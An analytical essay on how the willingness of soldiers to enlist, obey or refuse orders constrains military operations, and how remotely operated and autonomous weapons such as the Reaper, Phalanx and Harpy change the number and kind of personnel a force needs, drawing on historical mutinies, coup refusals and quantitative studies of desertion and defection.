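# How the consent of military personnel limits operations with autonomous weapons

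## What does a military need its personnel to agree to?

An armed force can do only what enough of its people are willing to do. Even when a government owns the weapons and issues the orders, people still have to enlist, drive the fuel trucks, load the guns and fire them when told to. The consent of military personnel is the willingness of people in or working for a military to enlist, stay, fight, obey orders and cooperate with its machines. Consent here includes willingness that a state has bought with wages or extorted with threats, as well as willingness freely given, so the term is broader than in medicine or contract law.

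Autonomous weapons matter here because they do work that a force would otherwise need willing people to do. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Militaries already own a few weapons that arguably fit this definition and many more that come close. The need for willing people has long limited what armies can do. Whether autonomous weapons remove that limit or only move it elsewhere depends on which kinds of willingness they make unnecessary.

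### Five kinds of willingness

A military asks its personnel to enlist and then to stay, which may mean renewing a contract or just not deserting. It asks them to fight with some effort and to obey particular orders, including ones they find foolish or repugnant. It also asks them to use their equipment as its designers and commanders intended.

People can give some of these and withhold others. A conscript may report on time and never desert, but deliberately fire over the enemy's heads. A sergeant with twenty years of good service may refuse one order to fire on a crowd. A keen gunner may switch off an automatic sight that he doesn't trust. The five also differ in how easily a superior can check on them. Desertion is easy to notice, but an officer at headquarters often can't tell whether a patrol found nobody or stopped soon after setting out.

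The Pentagon takes the last item on the list seriously. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, requires commanders to use them in keeping with their design, testing and operator training. The armed services must certify that operators have had that training, and the controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Operators can err through disuse, which means leaving a working automated system switched off or overriding it out of distrust, or through overreliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

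### Pay, conscription, punishment, comradeship, belief

Pay is the most obvious way to get people to enlist and stay. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and has since used wages, bonuses and college tuition to compete with civilian employers for recruits. Conscription fills the ranks without outbidding those employers. South Korea, for example, requires able-bodied men to serve for at least eighteen months. Militaries enforce conscription with punishment, which also keeps volunteers who change their minds from leaving. In the First World War, the British Army shot more than 250 of its soldiers for desertion.

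None of this explains very well why people fight hard at the front, where the pay is small relative to the danger and the military police are usually some distance away. In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, drawing on interviews with German prisoners of war, argued that soldiers kept fighting mainly out of comradeship, for as long as their small group held together, and that Nazi ideology mattered much less. The historian Omer Bartov later objected that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed such groups very quickly and the survivors kept fighting anyway, which he attributed to ideology and savage discipline. Belief can certainly lead people to enlist. Ukrainians queued outside recruiting offices within days of the Russian invasion of February 2022, despite the obvious danger.

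A conscript who serves because the alternative is prison has complied, but he hasn't agreed in the ordinary sense. His compliance lasts about as long as the threat does. It also extends only to what his superiors can see, so a threat gets him into the trench more reliably than it gets him to shoot straight. A state that coerces its soldiers still depends on the consent of the guards, military police and firing squads who carry out its threats. Courts martial can deal with a few dozen refusals much more easily than with tens of thousands at once, as French commanders learned in 1917. Still, conscript armies have fought most of the large wars of the past two centuries, and coerced compliance has usually been enough.

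Armies also reduce how often soldiers have to make choices. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, observes that basic training makes shooting, moving and communicating instinctive, because a soldier who hesitates in the field endangers himself and those around him. He cites a former US Army intelligence specialist who said that armies want soldiers to carry out the technical aspects of fighting automatically, but to start thinking again when the situation changes. A weapon that picks its own target takes this automation much further.

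### Which tasks the machines take over

Talk about "drones" tends to confuse where a person sits with what that person decides. An uncrewed system is any vehicle or aircraft with nobody aboard. A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon whose movement and fire a person controls from a distance. People usually describe what the person decides in terms of the "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

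The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the loop vocabulary to the Pentagon's categories. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and they include some guided missiles that home in on a target a person has chosen. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The directive counts human-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon because they don't need the operator's approval to engage, even though the operator can stop them.

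The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed American aircraft, is a standard example of remote operation. According to the 919th Special Operations Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, its basic crew is a pilot who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, another aircrew member who operates the sensors and weapons, and a mission coordinator when needed. A ground control station, a satellite link, and operations and maintenance crews support them on missions that run around the clock. The Reaper removes hardly any of an aircrew's tasks, since people still fly it, aim its weapons and fire them. But they are not aboard, so they don't risk dying if it is shot down.

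Many navies mount the Phalanx gun on their ships to defend against incoming missiles and aircraft. Although there are plenty of people aboard, the gun can search for, detect, track and fire on a target by itself, then assess whether it has destroyed it. It is a human-supervised weapon, a class that exists mainly because an attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. Saxon cites a 2015 estimate that at least thirty countries had defensive systems of this general sort. American policy is comparatively permissive about them. The directive exempts human-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases or crewed vessels against fast or massed attacks and their targets are objects, not people.

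The usual example of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop is Harpy, an Israeli munition that takes off from a ground vehicle, circles over an area for hours, and dives on enemy radars when it detects their signals. Saxon concludes that the last human decision is to launch it. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disputes this. It told him in 2015 that a person is always in the loop when the weapon acquires targets, and that the loitering mode does not exist in current systems. Yet its promotional material described a weapon that loiters for many hours, detecting and attacking radars autonomously. Advertising is decent evidence of what a weapon was built to do but not of how customers use it, so "arguably autonomous" seems about right for Harpy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reaches the same conclusion and adds a newer candidate,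 the Russian V2U, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any link to an operator. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is well placed to examine the wreckage but is not neutral.

| Task | Reaper (remotely operated) | Phalanx (human-supervised) | Harpy (autonomous, by Saxon's account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloting or steering | Pilot on the ground | Crew steer the ship; the gun turns itself | Automated |
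| Selecting and aiming at the target | Crew on the ground | Automated | Automated |
| Deciding to fire | Crew on the ground | Automated, but an operator can stop it | Automated after launch |
| Supervision during the attack | Continuous control | An operator watches | None required |
| Planning, launching or switching on | People | People | People |
| Maintenance | People | People | People |

The bottom two rows are the same in every column. Autonomous weapons take over the tasks closest to the target, but people still do the tasks further back, along with some new ones. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, sorts the remaining human controls into three kinds. People can limit the weapon's task in advance by type of target, area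 and duration; control its surroundings, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians; or supervise it and intervene. The first two require competent planning before the weapon is launched. The American directive adds work for testers, lawyers and trainers, and some of the testing has to be repeated whenever the software changes.

How much a weapon leaves to people is partly a matter of choice. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which, as Just Security points out, puts a human in the loop. The operator of such a drone can veto each attack because the company and its customers chose to allow it, and a later decision could remove that veto,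 perhaps without much change to the aircraft.

American policy would not clearly prevent the use of weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Defense Department's directive defines such weapons and sets out a process for approving them, while requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Congressional Research Service (2026) note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, this phrase means in practice that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. A Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive contains no such requirement, and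 its text supports his reading. A White House memorandum in 2026 ordered a review of the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change.

This distinction matters a great deal for consent. A Reaper crew can decline a particular strike after looking at the people on the screen. The operator of a weapon like Harpy can decline to launch it, but may have no chance after that to decline a particular strike.

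### Three effects that may pull apart

Automation can reduce the number of people a force needs for a given task. Anduril's advertising promises that one person can command a whole team of its cheap drones, but real operations often need more people, including mechanics and analysts.

Autonomous weapons can also change which people a force needs. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up robotic forces across the American military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that set 4 December as the date for directing the services on career fields for robotics. The Army had already ordered an expansion of its own robotics careers, along with autonomous units in aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineering,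 according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. These plans do not show how many existing jobs will disappear, but they suggest that the Pentagon expects to need a different sort of recruit, one with better civilian job offers than the average rifleman.

Automation can also change what a force asks its people to accept. It may reduce physical danger, since striking from a distance lowers the risk to pilots and aircrews. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports that drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. But automation may also make responsibility harder to bear. Boulanin and colleagues stress that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where, yet the official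 NOTUS quoted said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for its lawful use. Some people will find it easier to launch a machine than to shoot a man they can see, but others may object to answering for a death they didn't choose.

Together, these three changes can either weaken or strengthen the power of personnel to limit what a military can do. Suppose a task takes *k* willing people and the force has *N* people able to do it. Refusal stops the task only when more than *N* − *k* of them refuse. A brigade with 1,000 suitable soldiers and a task that needs 600 can continue despite 400 refusals. If machines reduce the need to ten specialists and the force has trained twelve, three refusals are enough to stop the task. If it has trained sixty, stopping the task takes fifty-one refusals, and the commander can pick the ten he trusts most. The result therefore depends on how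 many specialists the machines require, how many spare ones the force has, and how quickly it can train or hire more. It also depends on whether those specialists are more or less inclined to refuse than the soldiers they replaced, which can't be calculated this way.

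## When has refusal by soldiers limited what armies could do?

Soldiers have refused orders in most large wars, and their armies have usually gone on fighting. Refusal here means that a soldier or unit fails to carry out an order, whether openly, by delay or by desertion. Defection means that soldiers or units decide to stop defending their government or to join its opponents. It is hard to tell when either has limited what an army could do, because refusal both results from defeat and makes it more likely.

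### Refusal at the front

The French mutinies of 1917 changed the army's strategy without destroying it. In April General Robert Nivelle attacked the German lines on the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris, after promising a breakthrough within two days. His armies lost more than 100,000 men killed and wounded and didn't break through. Over the next two months soldiers in roughly half the army's divisions refused to go up to the line or to attack. Most of them were still willing to defend the trenches they already held, and the historian Leonard Smith has argued that they were in effect bargaining with their commanders over which orders were worth the casualties.

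The French mutineers got much of what they wanted. Nivelle's successor, Philippe Pétain, gave them more leave and better food. Courts martial convicted about 3,400 men and sentenced more than 500 to death, but the army shot only about fifty. Pétain also gave up large offensives, saying that he would wait for the tanks and the Americans, and for the rest of the year the French made only limited attacks. So the mutineers stopped their commanders from attacking on a large scale but left them able to defend.

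The case of American forces in Vietnam is less clear. As troops withdrew, refusal made it harder to use those who remained aggressively and helped to discredit the draft, but it probably did not cause the withdrawal. The US Army's desertion rate peaked in 1971 at about 73 per thousand soldiers. Army figures show 96 attacks by soldiers on their own officers and sergeants with grenades and other explosives in 1969, and 209 in 1970. Some patrols walked a short distance from base, sat down and radioed in false positions. In June 1971 Robert Heinl, a retired Marine colonel, wrote that the army in Vietnam was close to collapse. But President Nixon had begun withdrawing troops two years earlier, mainly because of opinion at home, and by the end of 1971 fewer than a third remained. Many soldiers refused because they could see the war was ending and didn't want to be the last to die in it.

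False patrol reports raise the possibility that most refusal never reaches the records. S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian, made the most famous claim of this kind in *Men Against Fire* (1947). He wrote that no more than 15 to 25 per cent of American riflemen in the Second World War had fired their weapons in a given battle, even when under attack. He based this on group interviews with infantry companies soon after combat. If he was right, far fewer soldiers had been willing to fire than their armies believed.

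Marshall's numbers on how many soldiers fired were probably wrong. The historian Roger Spiller went through Marshall's papers in the 1980s and found no tallies of who had fired. An officer who had accompanied Marshall on many of the interviews could not remember him asking the question. Marshall also gave inconsistent accounts of how many companies he had interviewed. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the Second World War, and found that they seldom complained of men failing to fire and sometimes complained of men firing too much. Plenty of other testimony describes soldiers who froze or aimed high, so the behaviour was real, but nobody has a reliable figure for how common it was.

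### What the large datasets add

Mutinies are memorable, so they are a poor guide to how often refusal matters. In *Divided Armies* (2020), the political scientist Jason Lyall tried to avoid this problem by collecting wars systematically. His dataset, Project Mars, covers 229 belligerents in 250 wars since 1800 and includes new measures of the timing and scale of mass desertion and defection, as he describes in EGAP's *Q&A with Members*. According to a review from NDU Press, 134 research associates working in 21 languages compiled the data, which contain 825 observations, each of one belligerent in one war. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) explains that a war qualifies if it caused at least 500 battle deaths and the two sides met in direct battle. These criteria exclude guerrilla campaigns but include many colonial wars that older datasets omitted.

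Lyall attributes poor performance to inequality between ethnic groups inside the army. His military inequality coefficient, described in a Wavell Room review (2021), runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (perfect inequality) and measures how far the state treats the groups in the ranks as full members of the political community, discriminates against them or represses them. He gives each group a score of 0 for full inclusion, 0.5 for discrimination or 1 for repression, multiplies it by the group's share of the army and adds up the results. An army with 60 per cent full members, 30 per cent from a group that faces discrimination and 10 per cent from a repressed group scores 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

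He then grades each army's performance. According to Strange Matters, an army starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each of four failings: suffering more deaths than it inflicts, losing more than 10 per cent of its force to desertion, losing more than 10 per cent to defection, and posting blocking detachments, which are units assigned to stop their own side from running away. It is sensible to include blocking detachments because an army that has to point guns at its own infantry has already lost much of their consent, even if nobody manages to desert.

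Extremely unequal armies had a 75 per cent predicted probability of unfavourable casualty ratios and mass desertion, Lawfare reports. Lyall supports the statistics with paired histories, including one of the Mahdist state in Sudan. After its rulers turned from relatively equal treatment of their peoples to harsh ethnic favouritism, desertion and defection plagued their army. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Jason Lyall’s “Divided Armies”*, commanders at Omdurman in 1898 sent their men in a frontal assault against British machine guns, partly because they feared that better tactics would give the men more chances to desert.

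Strange Matters objects that the coefficient has only three levels of treatment and ignores inequalities of class and sex. States that abuse minorities may also lose battles because they are badly run in other ways. Lyall controls for several of these, but I don't expect any dataset of this size to rule out all of them.

Lyall's measure dates from before the war, so it can't explain why the same army stands firm at one point in the war and surrenders at another. In *Until the Bitter End?*, Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) argue that soldiers watch what other soldiers do, because fighting is worthwhile only if enough comrades also fight. A soldier who fights while the rest run faces the full danger and achieves nothing. Surrendering or deserting lets him avoid that danger, but he risks punishment by his commanders or mistreatment by the enemy.

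Suppose a soldier gains *b* from fighting in a unit that holds together, loses *c* by fighting and loses *s* by giving up. If he thinks the chance that enough others will fight is *q*, he expects *qb* − *c* from fighting and −*s* from giving up, so he fights when *q* is greater than (*c* − *s*)/*b*. With *b* = 10, *c* = 7 and *s* = 2, he fights if he thinks the chance is better than 50 per cent. If his commanders threaten harsher punishment and raise *s* to 5, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. News that a neighbouring division has surrendered doesn't change *b*, *c* or *s*, but it lowers *q*, which can be enough to make him give up.

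To test this, Lehmann and Zhukov compiled data on 597 battles in 82 conflicts between states from 1939 to 2011. They gave more weight to recent surrenders than to older ones. When recent surrenders by the same army were one standard deviation higher, the logged number of soldiers surrendering in the next battle was 0.27 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.32). For surrenders by other armies facing the same enemy, the corresponding difference was 0.24. The published version of *Until the Bitter End?* (2018) concludes that mass surrender is unlikely without a recent precedent.

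The effect is moderate and fits the theory, but the data do not record what soldiers believed. A collapsing supply system could produce surrenders in three battles in a row even if no soldier heard about the others. Lehmann and Zhukov compare battles within the same war and account for expected losses, which removes some of this problem. They also point out that German troops surrendered in huge numbers in 1945 without any matching change in Nazi ideology, which is hard to explain by belief alone.

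### Ukraine and Russia

Many Ukrainian soldiers have deserted or gone absent during the war with Russia. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, as the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's AWOL and military desertion crisis* reports. That is equal to more than a fifth of the armed forces, which President Zelensky had put at about 880,000 a year earlier. Ihor Lutsenko, a soldier and former member of parliament, cited prosecutors' figures of 21,602 new cases of absence and desertion in October 2025, a record and almost 700 a day. Prosecutors stopped publishing the data the next month.

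Ukrainian law distinguishes absence without leave, where the soldier means to return, from desertion, where he means to stay away for good, but officials often give one total for both. Some absentees had left one unit to join another because official transfers were so slow, though the General Staff clamped down on this in 2025. More than 29,000 returned under an amnesty between November 2024 and August 2025. Even after generous deductions for these cases, Ukraine has probably passed the 10 per cent that Lyall counts as mass desertion. Ukraine's army doesn't have the deep ethnic inequality that he blames for it, so desertion on this scale evidently has other causes too.

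Absent soldiers and their officers told the Kyiv Independent that the causes included exhaustion, fear, shortages, and above all commanders they no longer trusted. One tank commander left after seven missions that he thought he wasn't meant to survive. Leadership seems to matter. *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that the mechanised brigade had up to 380 absences a month when Ihor Mykhailenko took it over in spring 2026, and that it later improved both recruitment and retention. At 380 absences a month, a brigade of 4,000 would have been empty in less than a year if nobody had come back. The account of the improvement comes from Mykhailenko himself, so it warrants some caution.

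Punishment has been a weak deterrent. Absence carries five to ten years in prison and desertion five to twelve, but deserters described working on building sites and eating in restaurants while officially wanted. Fedorov conceded in June 2026 that courts had convicted almost nobody, according to Mediafax's *Peste 200.000 de militari ucraineni sunt căutați de autorități*. More than 200,000 soldiers were still absent. Fedorov planned a stricter law for anyone who left after 12 June and offered earlier absentees a return without penalty until 20 September, but only 200 applied at first. Others deserted while training abroad. *Ukrainian soldiers use training in Germany to desert* (Myronyshena, 2026) relays a Die Zeit report that more than 80 soldiers disappeared while training in one German state.

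The latest figures come through Lenta.ru, a Russian outlet with an obvious interest in the subject. According to its *Нацполиция Украины раскрыла данные о числе найденых дезертиров ВСУ* (2026), Ukraine's national police counted 33,800 reports of absence over a year and a half, and only 12,500 of the soldiers had been located. In December, *На Украине резко подскочил уровень дезертирства* (2026), whose headline announces a sharp jump in desertion, cited a rise of almost 44 per cent in convictions for absence since the start of the year. Convictions also rise when courts work faster, so given Fedorov's complaints about enforcement, this is weak evidence that desertion itself increased.

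Desertion has limited what Ukraine can do. Russian troops advance through sectors where Ukraine has too few infantry to hold a continuous line. Lieutenant Colonel Kyrylo Berkal, deputy commander of the Third Army Corps, said that if fit absentees returned, Ukraine could counterattack along the entire front. He may be exaggerating, but Ukraine's army, like France's in 1917, can still defend while struggling to attack. Ukraine hopes robots will make up part of the shortage.

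Russia has relied more on money. In July 2024 President Putin raised the federal bonus for signing a military contract to 400,000 roubles, and the city of Moscow offered another 1.9 million, close to two years of average Russian pay. The bonuses attracted volunteers, many from poorer regions, and let the government avoid repeating the unpopular call-up of 2022. They did not guarantee that volunteers would want to stay, and since September 2022 the state has in practice not let contract soldiers leave when their terms expire. The independent Russian news outlet Mediazona counted about 10,000 court cases for absence and related offences in 2024. Commanders send many absentees straight back to the front without a trial, so the true number of absentees is higher, and the court count cannot be meaningfully compared with Ukraine's 200,000. Russia has kept attacking despite its deserters, which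 suggests that it could replace them with the money it was willing to spend.

### Orders to act at home

Refusal matters more when soldiers are ordered to move against their own citizens, because the government may need only a few units and may need them that night.

One officer's refusal can achieve very little. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese 38th Group Army near Beijing, received an order to take his troops into the capital and enforce martial law against student demonstrators. He passed the order on but declined to lead the troops himself. A court martial sent him to prison for five years. The army went in under another commander and, on the night of 3 June, was among the units that shot their way through the crowds towards Tiananmen Square.

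The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed after its leaders, who had one of the largest armies in the world, could not find a few hundred men for an assault. A committee of senior officials had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, inspected the building and declined to attack it because they expected heavy bloodshed. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, kept in touch with Yeltsin's side and held his men back. One tank battalion moved to protect the building. On the third day the defence minister, himself a member of the committee, ordered the troops out of the city.

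In Tunisia, President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011 after weeks of protest. Newspapers around the world credited the army chief, Rachid Ammar, with refusing an order to shoot. Later investigations found no good evidence that he had received such an order, and a Tunisian blogger said he had made the story up himself. The army did largely leave the repression to the police. Accounts of refusal like this one should be treated with caution, because generals have a reason to say they defied a ruler once he has fallen.

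Egypt's army announced on 31 January 2011 that it would not use force against the crowds demanding President Hosni Mubarak's removal. He resigned eleven days later and the generals took over. In 2013, after more mass protests, they removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, and that August security forces killed more than 800 of Morsi's supporters in one day. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* argues that the protesters and the security forces had colluded too much. The army had stopped defending one ruler without giving up any of its own power. Refusal can also be violent, and *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* finds that more than a third of the mutinies it records were.

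The clearest recent example of soldiers limiting an order by going slowly is from South Korea. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, and that he did not pass the order on to his men inside. Other officers delayed reinforcements. Soldiers broke windows and scuffled with parliamentary staff, but they did not fire, and within about three hours of the declaration 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and its ruling credited citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

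### How much does defection decide?

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often defection changes the outcome. The standard attempt to measure this is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

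The article counted only large-scale, systematic breakdowns in carrying out the regime's orders as security-force defection. Such defection occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns with defections were, in the article's words, 46 times more likely to succeed than those without. For violent campaigns, the difference was not statistically significant.

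The figure of 46 multiplies the ratio of successes to failures, not the probability of success. If one nonviolent campaign succeeds for every four that fail when the army stays loyal, multiplying by 46 gives 46 successes for every four failures, so the chance of success rises from 20 to 92 per cent. (This ignores campaigns with partial success, which the article treats separately.) That is still a very large difference, but it rests on only 94 nonviolent campaigns. In the later book, defections raise the probability of success by a smaller amount, 60 per cent, according to E-International Relations' review, *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

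The timing of defections is a more serious problem. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so a garrison that changed sides on the last day counts the same as one that mutinied in the first week. Generals who think a ruler is about to fall have good reason to abandon him, in which case the campaign's success has caused the defection. Huge crowds could also cause both defection and success. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation because it does not follow events over time. The data are also biased because they omit campaigns that governments crushed too early for anyone to record, and the troops presumably obeyed in many of those.

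Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, including many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, succeeded without a large defection. The article's theory predicted that nonviolent methods would make defection more likely, but it found no significant increase overall. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026) suggests that this is because different kinds of disloyalty were grouped together. When the paper separated them, it found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw support from it, while desertion and switching sides were more common in violent campaigns. This fits Moscow and Seoul, where the decisive units mostly just failed to do what the plan required.

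Chenoweth and Stephan's wider claim that nonviolence works better than violence is now under heavy dispute. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced their results and examined how overlooked cases might affect them. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, say that *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011), the book that grew out of the article, misreported some results and that modest changes to the statistical models remove the advantage of nonviolence. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. An erratum and corrected tables for the book appeared in April 2026. The dispute is mainly about violent versus nonviolent methods and does not overturn the association between defection and success, though the exact size of that association deserves less trust than it used to get.

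### Why troops usually obey

Governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010, according to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab. Troops or police obeyed in Bahrain in 2011 and in Belarus in 2020. In Myanmar, several thousand soldiers and police deserted after the 2021 coup, but the army as a whole kept killing protesters. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) note in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that brutal repression can end a nonviolent campaign quickly, as can widespread defection.

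Expected punishment partly explains the difference. A soldier who openly refuses to fire may face prison or worse, and his family may suffer too. Shirking is safer because commanders struggle to prove that a column could have arrived sooner. Nepstad (2013), in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, lists ten factors that influence whether security forces stay loyal, side with the resisters or split, and describes responses ranging from shirking to mutiny.

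Whether soldiers refuse also depends on their ties to the victims. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that differences of language, religion and culture can weaken a movement's influence over the soldiers facing it. In 1991 Indonesian troops in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor, fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited its forces largely from Sunnis, including foreigners, and used them against mostly Shia crowds. In Syria the government gave the worst of the repression to its most trusted divisions, whose officers came disproportionately from President Assad's own Alawite minority, while many Sunni conscripts deserted.

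Soldiers with the same fears and ties can behave differently because each has to guess what the others will do. A battalion commander ordered to clear a square by force, for example, must guess whether other units will refuse. If he refuses and enough of them do too, the government falls and nobody punishes him. If too few join him, he suffers a loss *L*, such as a prison sentence. If he obeys, he bears a moral burden *m* for shooting people, and if the government falls anyway, he also suffers retribution *R* from the new government.

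| | Enough other units refuse | Too few other units refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He refuses | 0 | −*L* |
| He obeys | −*m* − *R* | −*m* |

Suppose an officer believes there is a probability *p* that enough others will refuse. He loses *L* if he refuses and too few others do. If he obeys, he loses *m*, plus a further *R* if enough others refuse. His expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* from refusing and *m* + *pR* from obeying, so he refuses when *p* is greater than (*L* − *m*)/(*L* + *R*). If *L* = 10, *m* = 2 and *R* = 6, that threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 25 per cent if the people in the square are his neighbours and *m* rises to 6. It rises to about 69 per cent if *m* stays at 2 and the government doubles the punishment, *L*, to 20. Nobody can measure these quantities in a real officer, but the direction of each effect is plausible. A commander whose *m* exceeds his *L* refuses even if he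 expects to be alone, and Xu seems to have been such a commander.

The same group of remaining commanders can settle into either obedience or refusal, because each does what they expect the others to do. Either expectation proves correct if they all share it. Private disgust with the government can therefore spread through most of an army without producing a single refusal, as long as commanders still expect each other to obey.

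A small difference in one commander's willingness to refuse can decide whether a whole army refuses. In a hypothetical army of ten battalions whose commanders can see one another, one commander will refuse unprompted, another after seeing one refusal, another after seeing two, and so on up to nine. The first refusal sets off the second, and eventually all ten refuse. If the commander who needed to see one refusal instead needs to see two, the first battalion refuses, nobody follows, and the government arrests its commander. An observer who interviewed all ten commanders beforehand would hardly have noticed a difference between the two armies. This may help explain why regimes that look extremely stable sometimes collapse within days. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) connects this puzzle to the measures rulers take to protect themselves from their own forces.

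In South Korea, the same branch of the army moved from one outcome to the other. In May 1980 special forces paratroopers obeyed orders to put down protests in the city of Gwangju and helped to kill well over a hundred civilians. In 1996 a court convicted the generals responsible, two of whom had since served as president. The officers at the National Assembly in 2024 had grown up with that history. They had good reason to think that *R* was large, and they could see on their phones that legislators, reporters and thousands of citizens were already resisting. Delaying also kept *L* small while the outcome was in doubt.

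Governments that expect soldiers to refuse orders try to make them believe that others will obey. They cut telephone lines, isolate barracks and send in the most reliable unit first so that the others see it obey. In Beijing in 1989, the leadership brought in troops from many parts of the country. Any commander who considered holding back could expect the rest to go on without him, as Xu's own army did.

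## How many people do uncrewed and autonomous weapons still need?

Machines that replace battalions still need staff, who can quit or refuse orders like anyone else in uniform. A ruler or general who turns to machines out of worry about refusal would therefore still face that risk.

### The people behind one Reaper

The US Air Force counts its drone work in combat air patrols. A patrol keeps one aircraft over an area day and night, which takes several aircraft and several shifts of crew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, a patrol by the MQ-9 Reaper or its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, took about 170 people. A patrol by the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance aircraft, took about 260, including about 160 imagery analysts. Both figures predate the Predator's retirement in 2018, so today's could be lower.

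Few of the 170 people needed for each patrol fly the aircraft. In 2008 the Air Force set its optimum at ten pilots per patrol, although its units usually had fewer. Adding a sensor operator for each pilot gives twenty people at the controls, about 12 per cent of the total. The others launch and land the aircraft from bases nearer the fighting, maintain them, keep the satellite links working, forecast the weather and watch hours of video. In 2016 Air Force Reserve Command counted more than 30 career fields involved in the patrols. The Air Force was then flying 60 patrols a day, which comes to 10,200 people at 170 per patrol.

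The Air Force also put the staff of an F-16 fighter mission at fewer than 100, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the Reaper's 170, because an F-16 usually lands within a few hours while the 170 people cover a whole day. Newspapers nonetheless concluded that drones need more people than crewed aircraft do. Reaper patrols still needed many people, and the Air Force had trouble finding enough of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a 2016 proposal to double the number of pilots and sensor operators and buy 75 more Reapers, which would have added 3,000 airmen in 17 squadrons, or 40 for each extra aircraft.

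### Small crews in Ukraine

Ukraine's most common attack drones need far fewer people, partly because they don't come back. These first-person-view drones are small, cheap aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. Each team flies one drone at a time and usually has three or four members: the pilot, a navigator who follows the map and the picture from a separate reconnaissance drone, a technician who prepares the drones and fits the explosives, and often a driver.

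Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. At that rate, a team has to launch an average of two and a half to five drones for each one that arrives. Software that steers the drone for the last few hundred metres can improve those odds when jamming cuts the pilot's signal, but it doesn't reduce the number of people in the team.

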